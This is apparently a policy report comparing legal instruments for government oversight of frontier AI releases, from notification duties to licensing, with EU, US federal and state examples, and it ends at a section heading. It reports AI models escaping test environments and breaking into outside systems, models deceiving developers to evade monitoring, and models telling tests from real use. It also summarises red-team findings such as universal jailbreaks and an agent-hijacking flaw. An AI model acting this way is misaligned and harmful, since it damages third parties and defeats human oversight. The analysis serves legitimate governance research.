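# From Notification to Licensing: The Legal Instruments for Government Oversight of AI Model Releases

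## Six kinds of government oversight and how to tell them apart

The company that trains an AI model usually decides when to release it. Governments can take part in that decision in six legally distinct ways. The lightest is a duty to tell an agency about the release, and the heaviest is a licence, without which the release is unlawful. The four in between are testing that a developer may refuse, consultation, review with a deadline, and clearance product by product. The debate centres on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models about as capable as the best that exist at the time. Few countries have settled that debate. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference examined 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and found "relatively stable arrangements" for mitigating risks and controlling deployment in five of them.

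### From internal use to open weights

Deployment means making a model available for use, and a frontier model usually goes through it in stages.

The first users are the developer's own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) treats this internal use as deployment rather than development because the model is already doing real work. The paper cites a statement by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal model may have permission to alter experimental code or launch training runs. Outsiders see very little of this because internal use doesn't generate the user reports, press coverage and independent research that a public product does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*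 (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) makes the same complaint about the models that developers use to automate their own AI research.

In many cases, developers next give chosen partners a limited preview. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive them. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that general release typically follows the partner phase, so the public may wait longer still.

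General access opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. The model stays on servers the developer controls, so the developer can log use, tighten the safeguards or switch the service off. In an open-weight release, the developer gives up that control by publishing the weights, the numerical parameters that training produced, which anyone can download and run. The Centre for Future Generations warns in *Beyond the binary* that others can then retrain the model to get round its safeguards, and that nobody can contain the copies. Monitoring is also less effective than for a hosted service, because developers have limited means of tracing versions once they spread, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A government that wants a say over an open-weight model therefore has to act before release.

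A law that uses the word "deploy" may not cover all of these stages. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, which excludes purely internal use (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in the legislation database AGORA). A separate provision requires large developers to send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

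### What counts as catastrophic

Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage from misuse of a model or loss of control over it. SB 53 sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The statute excludes harm from information that people could already get in much the same form from a source other than such a model.

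The World Internet Conference sets a higher threshold, reserving the term for consequences that are widespread and hard to reverse, up to threats to humanity's survival. It says that the evidence so far comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It also found that reliable testing before deployment had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Any form of oversight that depends on a government assessment faces the same problem.

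Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that governments have tended to regulate after a disaster. For example, the United States created its aviation regulator after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that if AI systems escape human control, regulating afterward may be too late. This case for acting before release is strongest for harms that nobody can undo, and much weaker for ordinary faults that a developer can patch.

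### Statutes, agencies, courts and executive orders

A government that wants to act early needs the legal power to do so. A US federal agency generally gets its powers from statutes passed by Congress. It uses them mainly to make rules, which usually bind everyone in some class from then on, and to decide individual cases. The *Administrative Procedure Act* (National Archives), the general law on how agencies must act, defines the outcome of a case as an "order" and counts licensing decisions as orders.

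A company that suffers a concrete injury from an agency's decision can generally ask a federal court to set it aside. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) lists the usual grounds: the agency went beyond its statute, acted arbitrarily or failed to explain itself, or skipped a required procedure. But courts review only "final agency action", and some have refused to review press releases and negotiating positions. A company that complies with an informal request may therefore have no decision to challenge.

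Courts also no longer have to accept any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in 2024, and courts now exercise independent judgement, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron Framework*. This makes it riskier for an agency to stretch an old statute to cover a new technology. Under the "major questions doctrine", courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher therefore conclude that a system of government approval for AI models would need new legislation.

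A president cannot fill the gap alone, because an executive order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated (Richards, *Executive Orders*, 2021). An order can direct agencies in using the authority they already hold, which may have serious consequences for a company, but it cannot create a new power over private firms. It is also easy to undo. President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 AI order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

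### The five-question test

Statutes and press releases use words such as "approval", "review" and "notification" loosely. It is safer to classify a scheme by how it works, and five questions do most of the sorting:

1. Is it compulsory?
2. Does the government get information before the release?
3. Does the government assess that information?
4. What happens if the government says nothing?
5. Can permission carry conditions, and can the government withdraw it?

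Government oversight of AI model releases can use six instruments. *Notification* is a legal duty to tell the government something, but the developer doesn't need permission to go ahead. *Voluntary testing* is an examination by government evaluators that the developer may lawfully refuse. *Consultation* is an exchange of views before a decision, and it binds neither side. *Review* gives the government a fixed period to examine a release, which may then go ahead unless the government objects. *Preclearance* bars the release of a particular product until the government approves it. *Licensing* is a continuing permission for a product, an activity or a whole firm. It comes with conditions, and the agency can suspend or revoke it.

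| Instrument | Compulsory? | Information before release? | Government assessment? | Effect of silence | Conditions or withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Yes | Sometimes; some duties arise only afterwards | Not necessarily | None; the release needs no answer | No |
| Voluntary testing | No | Usually | Yes | Release may go ahead | Only terms the developer accepts |
| Consultation | Sometimes | Yes | Informal views at most | Release may go ahead | No |
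| Review | Yes | Yes | Yes, against a deadline | Release may go ahead when the period ends | Varies; the agency may seek changes in return for not objecting |
| Preclearance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Release stays unlawful | Conditions are common; withdrawal depends on the statute |
| Licensing | Yes | Yes, about the product or the firm | Yes, and it can continue after release | Unlicensed release stays unlawful | Yes, both |

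The fourth question, about silence, identifies the default rule, which determines who bears the burden of delay. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) describes a spectrum of permits from "permitted until prohibited" to "prohibited until permitted". Suppose an agency has too few evaluators and a queue of models. Under review, the deadline passes and the models go to market before the agency has finished examining them, while under preclearance they all stay off the market, including the harmless ones. Mark and Scher, who favour government approval, concede that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

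The line between preclearance and licensing is finer, and US law doesn't separate the two. In the National Archives text, a "license" includes any agency "approval, registration" or "other form of permission", so preclearance is also a kind of licence. The distinction is still useful because preclearance is a one-time approval at release, while an agency can suspend a licence six months later if someone discovers what the model can do. Suspension can shut down a hosted service, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

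### Misleading names and mixed schemes

Official names can understate or overstate how strict a form of oversight is. A manufacturer that files a US "premarket notification" for a medical device must wait for the Food and Drug Administration to clear the device before selling it. The testing framework in the June 2026 order is formally voluntary, but *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, predicts that every developer that understands its own interests will take part.

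Biber and Ruhl define a permit, "regardless of what it is called", as an agency's discretionary grant of permission, made under a statute and subject to judicial review, to do something the statute would otherwise prohibit. The device "notification" meets this definition. A voluntary framework does not, because release was already lawful and any pressure on developers to take part comes from something other than a ban on release. The definition settles how an instrument is classified in law, but not how it works in practice. Statistics can also obscure these distinctions. The World Internet Conference counts "deployment approval, licensing or filing" as a single indicator, although a filing may not require a response.

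Schemes often combine instruments. Under the June 2026 order, developers can consult the government about whether a model falls within the framework, submit it for testing, and then work with officials to choose the trusted partners. A government can also move from one instrument to another over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a progression that starts with notice of planned frontier training runs, could expand to a compulsory risk assessment before each run, and might end in approval by a regulator. These steps concern training, but they could also apply to release.

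On paper, the table runs roughly from the weakest kind of oversight to the strongest, but in practice a licence can require very little. Biber and Ruhl describe "general permits", which an agency issues in advance for a whole class of activity. In the loosest versions, a firm below certain thresholds does not have to apply or even give notice, so it is effectively exempt. A notification law with tight deadlines and penalties could require more of a developer than that.

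Which models an oversight law covers matters as well as how much power it gives regulators. Kwon and Casper compared California's SB 53 with a federal bill of September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would let regulators request a developer's code, data and model weights, far more than California asks for. But its enforcement applies only when a company releases a system externally, and regulators would already have to know which companies to investigate. California receives only summaries, which nobody independently checks, but they also cover unreleased models.

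## Notification, a duty to tell the government

The summaries of internal-use risk that California collects are a form of notification, because a developer must send them but doesn't have to wait for an answer. Every duty of this kind has five parts. The trigger is the event that creates the duty, such as opening a business, planning a large training run or discovering an accident. The content is what the firm must disclose, and the deadline is how long it has to do so. The recipient is normally a regulator. The penalty applies to a firm that stays silent or lies, while the activity itself remains lawful.

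How the government can use a notice depends largely on what triggers it. If planning a training run triggers the duty, the government may hear about a model months before its release, whereas an incident report can only arrive after something has gone wrong.

### Telecommunications: notify and start at once

European telecoms law has used notification in place of licensing for more than twenty years. Rules from 1997 allowed governments to demand an individual licence from many operators. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2002/20/EC* (2002), the "Authorisation Directive", replaced most of these licences with a general authorisation, a set of rules that covers every operator without an application. A country may require a firm to notify the regulator, but the firm may begin as soon as it has done so, without waiting for "an explicit decision or any other administrative act".

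The notice contains little more than the details needed for a register entry: the company's name and registration number, its address and contact people, a short description of the service and an expected start date. The regulator can ask for more later, for example to check that the company is following the rules, but it cannot make that information a condition of entering the market.

Most of the regulator's powers therefore apply only after the firm has started work. If the regulator finds a breach, it must tell the firm and hear its side. It can then fine the firm and order it to stop the breach. If the breaches are serious or repeated and these measures have failed, it can bar the firm from providing the service. When a breach poses an immediate and serious threat to public safety, security or health, the regulator can act first and hear the firm afterwards. These emergency measures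 last up to three months and can be extended for three more.

Operators may still need permission in advance to use scarce resources. For example, an operator that needs its own radio frequencies may have to apply for them, partly because one operator's signal can interfere with another's. Regulators normally have six weeks to decide on such an application.

The European Electronic Communications Code replaced the directive in December 2020 and kept the same rule. Article 12 limits the notice to eight items and forbids member states to add others. National regulators forward each notice to BEREC, their joint body, which keeps an EU-wide database.

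A reform now under negotiation could change this slightly. In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Networks Act that would repeal the Code but keep the general authorisation. According to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, *Digital Networks Act* (2026), a firm could operate in several countries with a single confirmation from one national regulator. If the firm had to wait for that confirmation before starting, it would depend on an official reply, which the 2002 directive tried to prevent. When ministers discussed the proposal in June 2026, Sweden suggested replacing the single confirmation with a simple national notification, and Slovenia wanted to keep the present system, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *EU countries want to simplify “single passport” provided for by DNA*. The text was then still under technical examination.

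Notification works for telecoms because regulators know what a telephone network does and roughly how it can fail. (US export law has similarly replaced licences with notices for many encryption products.) An AI regulator that received only a company name, a short description and a start date would learn almost nothing about how dangerous a model is, so AI laws require much more.

### President Biden's reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

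President Biden created the first US federal duty to notify the government about frontier AI when he signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It applied to companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a powerful "dual-use" model. Until the Commerce Department chose another definition, that meant any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

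The order relied on the Defense Production Act for its legal authority. The act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

The White House said in January 2024 that it had begun using the Act to compel reports. That September, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports from companies that expected to cross the threshold within six months. BIS had not finalised the rule when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so the duty lasted less than fifteen months.

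The order's great advantage was that it covered models that did not exist yet. A developer knows how much computing power it has set aside for training, so a computing threshold is easy to apply before training starts. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and better algorithms can produce an equally capable model from a smaller training run. The reporting duty also gave officials no power to stop a release if a report concerned them.

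### The EU's early notice and its fuller report

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will, so the notice can come well before release. The developer may argue that its model does not pose such a risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may reject the argument.

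This notice is meant to classify models, not to fully assess their safety. It lets the Commission identify which models are subject to the stricter duties in Article 55, under which developers must test their models, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

The fuller account comes through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code the Commission published in July 2025. A signatory whose model poses systemic risk sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on the risks it found, the safeguards it chose and its reasons for going ahead. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full version up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report first. The lawyer Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for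 GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

The code also sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

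These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the powers that took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models and evaluate them, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

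As a corrective measure, the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said at a press briefing on 11 September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can also evaluate models before release, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Notification is still not a licence, because a developer doesn't have to wait for an evaluation, and if the Commission does nothing, the model goes on sale. The design resembles the telecoms rules, but the notice contains much more information.

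### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's law takes effect the same day as New York's, but its requirements for safety frameworks and audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois places its heaviest obligations on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), a threshold California also uses.

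| Law | In force | Information around release | Deadline for incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; full report to the AI Office, normally by release | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Public report before or at release | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or safety |
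| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Public safety plan, not necessarily before release | 72 hours |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Public report on each new frontier model | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or safety |

Many of the duties in these laws are to publish information rather than to notify the government. In California, a developer must put a "transparency report" on its website describing a new model's capabilities, its intended uses and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes this as a duty to publish before release, but the statute also accepts a report published "concurrently with" the model's release. State officials may therefore see the report at the same time as the public. By contrast, developers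 send the summaries of internal-use risk confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Incident reports go to the government in all three states, which differ mainly in when the reports are due. California gives developers 15 days from discovery. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed copying that rule, but legislators held out for 72 hours and for requiring reports even when a company only reasonably believes an incident has happened (Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025)). A company that suspects a serious failure therefore cannot wait for an internal investigation to confirm it before reporting, so some reports will turn out to be false alarms. The Illinois legislature also chose 72 hours, with 24 hours for imminent risks of death or serious physical harm, according to Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model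 oversight*.

The reports can be very short. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the legal database CounselStack's text. New York requires the same information, according to the publisher IRMI. Neither state requires the report to include the cause of the failure or the developer's response, so an official would have to ask for them, but speed matters more than detail if the aim is to warn other people. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the federal government and other state bodies, but the public cannot obtain them through a records request (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)).

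SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Tampering with or stealing a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, as does losing control of a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. Only one category requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but excludes deception during a test meant to provoke it. Many near misses would not qualify, although a regulator would most like to know about those.

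The fines are modest for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's original bill would have allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final version cut these to $1 million and $3 million (Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* (2025)). The EU maximum for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would be $300 million. Illinois relies partly on outside checks, and is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

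### A report filed on release day

A developer can meet the EU code's deadline by sending regulators a complete and honest risk report three hours before releasing the model. California would accept a public report posted at the moment of release. New York's original bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before release and give them to the authorities. The final law still requires developers to publish safety plans, but no longer requires them to do so before release, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

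This report cannot prevent the release. Officials would hardly have time to read it, and one who found something alarming would have no quick way to stop the launch. An official in Brussels could recommend an evaluation and eventually a withdrawal, but withdrawal would come too late for a model with open weights. California's SB 53 provides for fines but not for withdrawal.

The report still has some value. Officials can warn hospitals or network operators about a new capability on the first day instead of inferring it from user complaints. The report also commits the developer to a written account, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* notes that SB 53 forbids false statements about catastrophic risk. Finally, a company that must describe its risk assessment has a reason to do one. This effect is probably the most important because it happens before release, but it is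 also the hardest to measure, and it depends on the company caring what regulators will think.

Under the EU's present rules, the early notice contains little information about how dangerous the model is, and the detailed report may arrive too late for officials to act on it. If the full report were due 30 days before release, officials could ask the developer questions and try to persuade it, but it could still launch on the day it had planned. To stop the launch, officials would need the power to object, which a review would give them.

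### The first enforcement, in 2026

An incident tested these duties almost as soon as the EU could enforce them. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from "a company blog post". If he is right, the EU's reporting rules failed in their basic purpose of making sure the regulator is told first.

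But it isn't clear that the rules applied. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". A model that escapes from a test acts on real systems, but nobody set out to test it there, so either reading is arguable. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act reaches such models, and lawyers disagree, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). California's law has a similar gap. A break-in at another company that injures nobody would be covered only if it fit the category for deceptive models, and it might not.

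Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, and in September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

The AI Office responded on 24 August with its first formal requests for information, which included extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler describes. More than 30 companies received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). In October the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because it considered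 the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews). By 6 December it was assessing their replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

So far, the office's power to demand information has been more visible than developers' duty to volunteer it. To use that power, the office has to know what to ask and have staff to read the replies. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, through which it can learn of incidents that a developer doesn't report.

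Less information is public in the United States. California's law has been in force all year, but its incident reports are confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to begin publishing anonymised annual summaries until 2027. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether developers are reporting few incidents because few have occurred, because the law's definition excludes most of them, or because developers are not complying.

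## Voluntary testing by government evaluators

An agency that relies on notices must trust much of what a developer writes about its model. Testing lets officials find out for themselves what the model can do. In the United States and Britain, they test mainly under voluntary agreements with developers. The American evaluators work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The British evaluators work at the AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department.

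### What a testing agreement contains

The agreement is between a government body and a company, and it covers the company's upcoming models rather than a single product. CAISI's evaluators can examine a model both before and after its public release, as NIST explains in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

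Evaluators want versions without safeguards because a model's refusal to discuss a pathogen reveals very little about its knowledge of the subject. Testing these versions lets them measure the knowledge and skill that an attacker would get by stealing the weights. They can also test the model with its safeguards on to measure how much effort it takes to get past them.

The tests focus on national security. According to The Next Web, evaluators check whether a model could help make biological weapons, automate cyberattacks, or act autonomously in ways that people might struggle to control at scale. Some testing can take place in classified settings, presumably so that evaluators can use secret knowledge about weapons or computer vulnerabilities.

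The developer learns what the evaluators found, since one purpose of the agreements is to encourage "voluntary product improvements". Staff from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security. The public is not entitled to the results. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but NIST announced the total without individual results. The White House has also kept confidential its separate testing framework under the June 2026 executive order, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked the president to publish the framework.

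A bad result has no automatic consequences. The developer may fix the problem, delay the launch, limit who gets the model, or release it unchanged. CAISI can urge the company to address its concerns and can tell other agencies. One of those agencies might have its own power to act, for example under export law, but the testing agreement doesn't grant it.

### From two agreements to five

President Biden's administration set up CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2023. The institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. President Trump's administration renamed it CAISI and shifted its focus to standards and national security. The administration also renegotiated both agreements to suit its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced three more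 agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

The agreements therefore outlived the compulsory reporting duty in President Biden's 2023 order. A voluntary arrangement can survive a change of government if the companies and the new officials both find it useful. Officials can rewrite it without going to Congress, but that flexibility also exposes it to politics. Shortly before the May announcement, the White House reportedly pushed out CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) nevertheless describes the new agreements as part of a White House turn towards safety.

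Britain's institute started in November 2023 and works on much the same terms, testing models before and after release with the developer's consent. It has run joint tests with the Americans but has been more willing than they have to publish general findings. In a December 2025 report on trends, it said it had found a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. But these were getting harder to find. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

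That comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse, so it doesn't show that safeguards are improving everywhere. It does illustrate that when a developer truthfully reports that its model refuses dangerous requests, a government tester can add how long those refusals hold up against a determined attacker.

### Three tests and their outcomes

In December 2024 the two institutes published a joint test of o1, an OpenAI model that reasons in steps before answering. They had tested it before its launch but published the results about two weeks afterwards. For the cyber part, the American institute gave o1 and older models the same 40 publicly available security puzzles. The new model solved 45 per cent of them, including three cryptography puzzles that none of the others could solve, while the best older model solved 35 per cent. That is a difference of four puzzles, which is weak evidence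 for deciding whether a model is safe to release, and the institutes cautioned that their time and resources were limited.

In September 2025, OpenAI described CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites and other software for its user. CAISI had early access to the product and continued attacking it after the July launch. Its evaluators found two previously unknown security flaws. A skilled attacker who combined these flaws with a method of diverting the agent from its task could have taken over the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI reporting them.

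Anthropic published a similar account the same month. It had given American and British evaluators successive versions of its classifiers, which screen conversations for help with dangerous weapons, before using them to protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The evaluators found several weaknesses, including a general method of getting round the classifiers. Anthropic said that this led it to restructure its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

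These are good results for an agency with no power to order anything. However, the accounts of the two repairs come from the companies, which had an incentive to publicise only the problems they had already solved. The repairs were also a small burden compared with cancelling a launch. In none of the three cases did a government finding keep the model off the market, so they don't show what a developer would do if the only adequate remedy were not to release.

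### Access in return for having no power

Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that evaluators see more because developers face no penalty for a bad result. If a failed test could block a release worth billions of dollars, the developer would have reason to let its lawyers decide what evaluators may see, to supply only what the law requires, and to tune the model to the test. Under voluntary testing, the developer can treat evaluators as free expert help and show them unfinished safeguards while these are still easy to change.

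The access developers have given fits this argument. In the work OpenAI described in 2025, the British evaluators received prototypes of safeguards, versions of the models without them, OpenAI's internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its misuse-monitoring system. Few companies would volunteer all that to an agency looking for grounds to refuse permission. Voluntary agreements can also be changed quickly. NIST says that CAISI's were drafted to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, whereas an agency that writes its tests into a regulation may need months or years to replace them.

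The comparison with compulsory testing is still incomplete. A statute can demand access to a model without safeguards, and the EU's power to evaluate models is too new to show whether evaluators get less under compulsion. The voluntary arrangement also weakens if refusing a test has consequences, such as the loss of government business, because a developer would then have reason to be as guarded as it would be with a regulator.

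The objection to voluntary testing is that the developer chooses which models to hand over and when, and can stop doing so. At the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023, leading companies backed government testing before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given the British institute access before release. Google confirmed to *Time* that it gave the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 only after releasing the model to the public. Testing after release can still lead to repairs, but only on a hosted model.

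A developer can also keep its promise but leave evaluators very little time. Evaluators need days or weeks to learn how a new model behaves and to build tools that bring out its full ability, so a short trial tends to underestimate that ability. Making testing compulsory doesn't solve this by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory CAISI evaluations with a deadline, after which developers could release the model even if CAISI had not finished. It concludes that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A lack of staff limits voluntary testing in the same way, and under a voluntary agreement the agency also can't insist on more time.

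Timing is also a problem because the agreements centre on a model's public release. The Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own test environment, and an evaluation just before launch can miss accidents that happen inside the company months earlier. Testing agreements could cover internal models too, since CAISI has already examined some that remain unreleased, but developers would have to offer them early enough.

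### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The accidents of 2026 led to a different kind of voluntary promise. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of checks on the training and deployment of their frontier models. They would watch for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

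The document had no timetable. The companies agreed to one on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The dates below come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), which lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date agreed in December |
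|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
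| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The company chooses and hires the auditors, who report to a committee of its own board, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). None of the four points requires anyone to send the findings to CAISI, another agency or the public. Although the president signed it, the Joint Commitment is self-regulation rather than voluntary testing as this report uses the term, because no government evaluator has to take part. Its signatories also differ from the companies that have agreements with CAISI. Microsoft has a testing agreement but didn't sign the Joint Commitment, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but weren't among the five companies whose agreements CAISI had announced by May.

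A company that breaks the promise faces no penalty under the document. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that officials announced no means of enforcing it. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and Stan found no date by which the auditor must finish. For the board committees, the document sets only an "aim".

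The signatories also did not settle who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it left out the main risks. Desai's company sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but the promise does leave this gap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes standard levels of assurance, so that readers would know how much a given audit can establish, and calls for credible oversight of auditors.

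The White House has relied on voluntary commitments before. In July 2023, seven companies made safety commitments to President Biden, some of which called for outside scrutiny. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that these commitments also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Judging by what they later made public, the companies kept their commitments unevenly and did especially poorly on protecting model weights.

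The 2026 version is more specific, and its dates will at least let outsiders see whether a company has hired anyone. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, however, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law, as Illinois has already done with the outside audit.

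## Consultation before release

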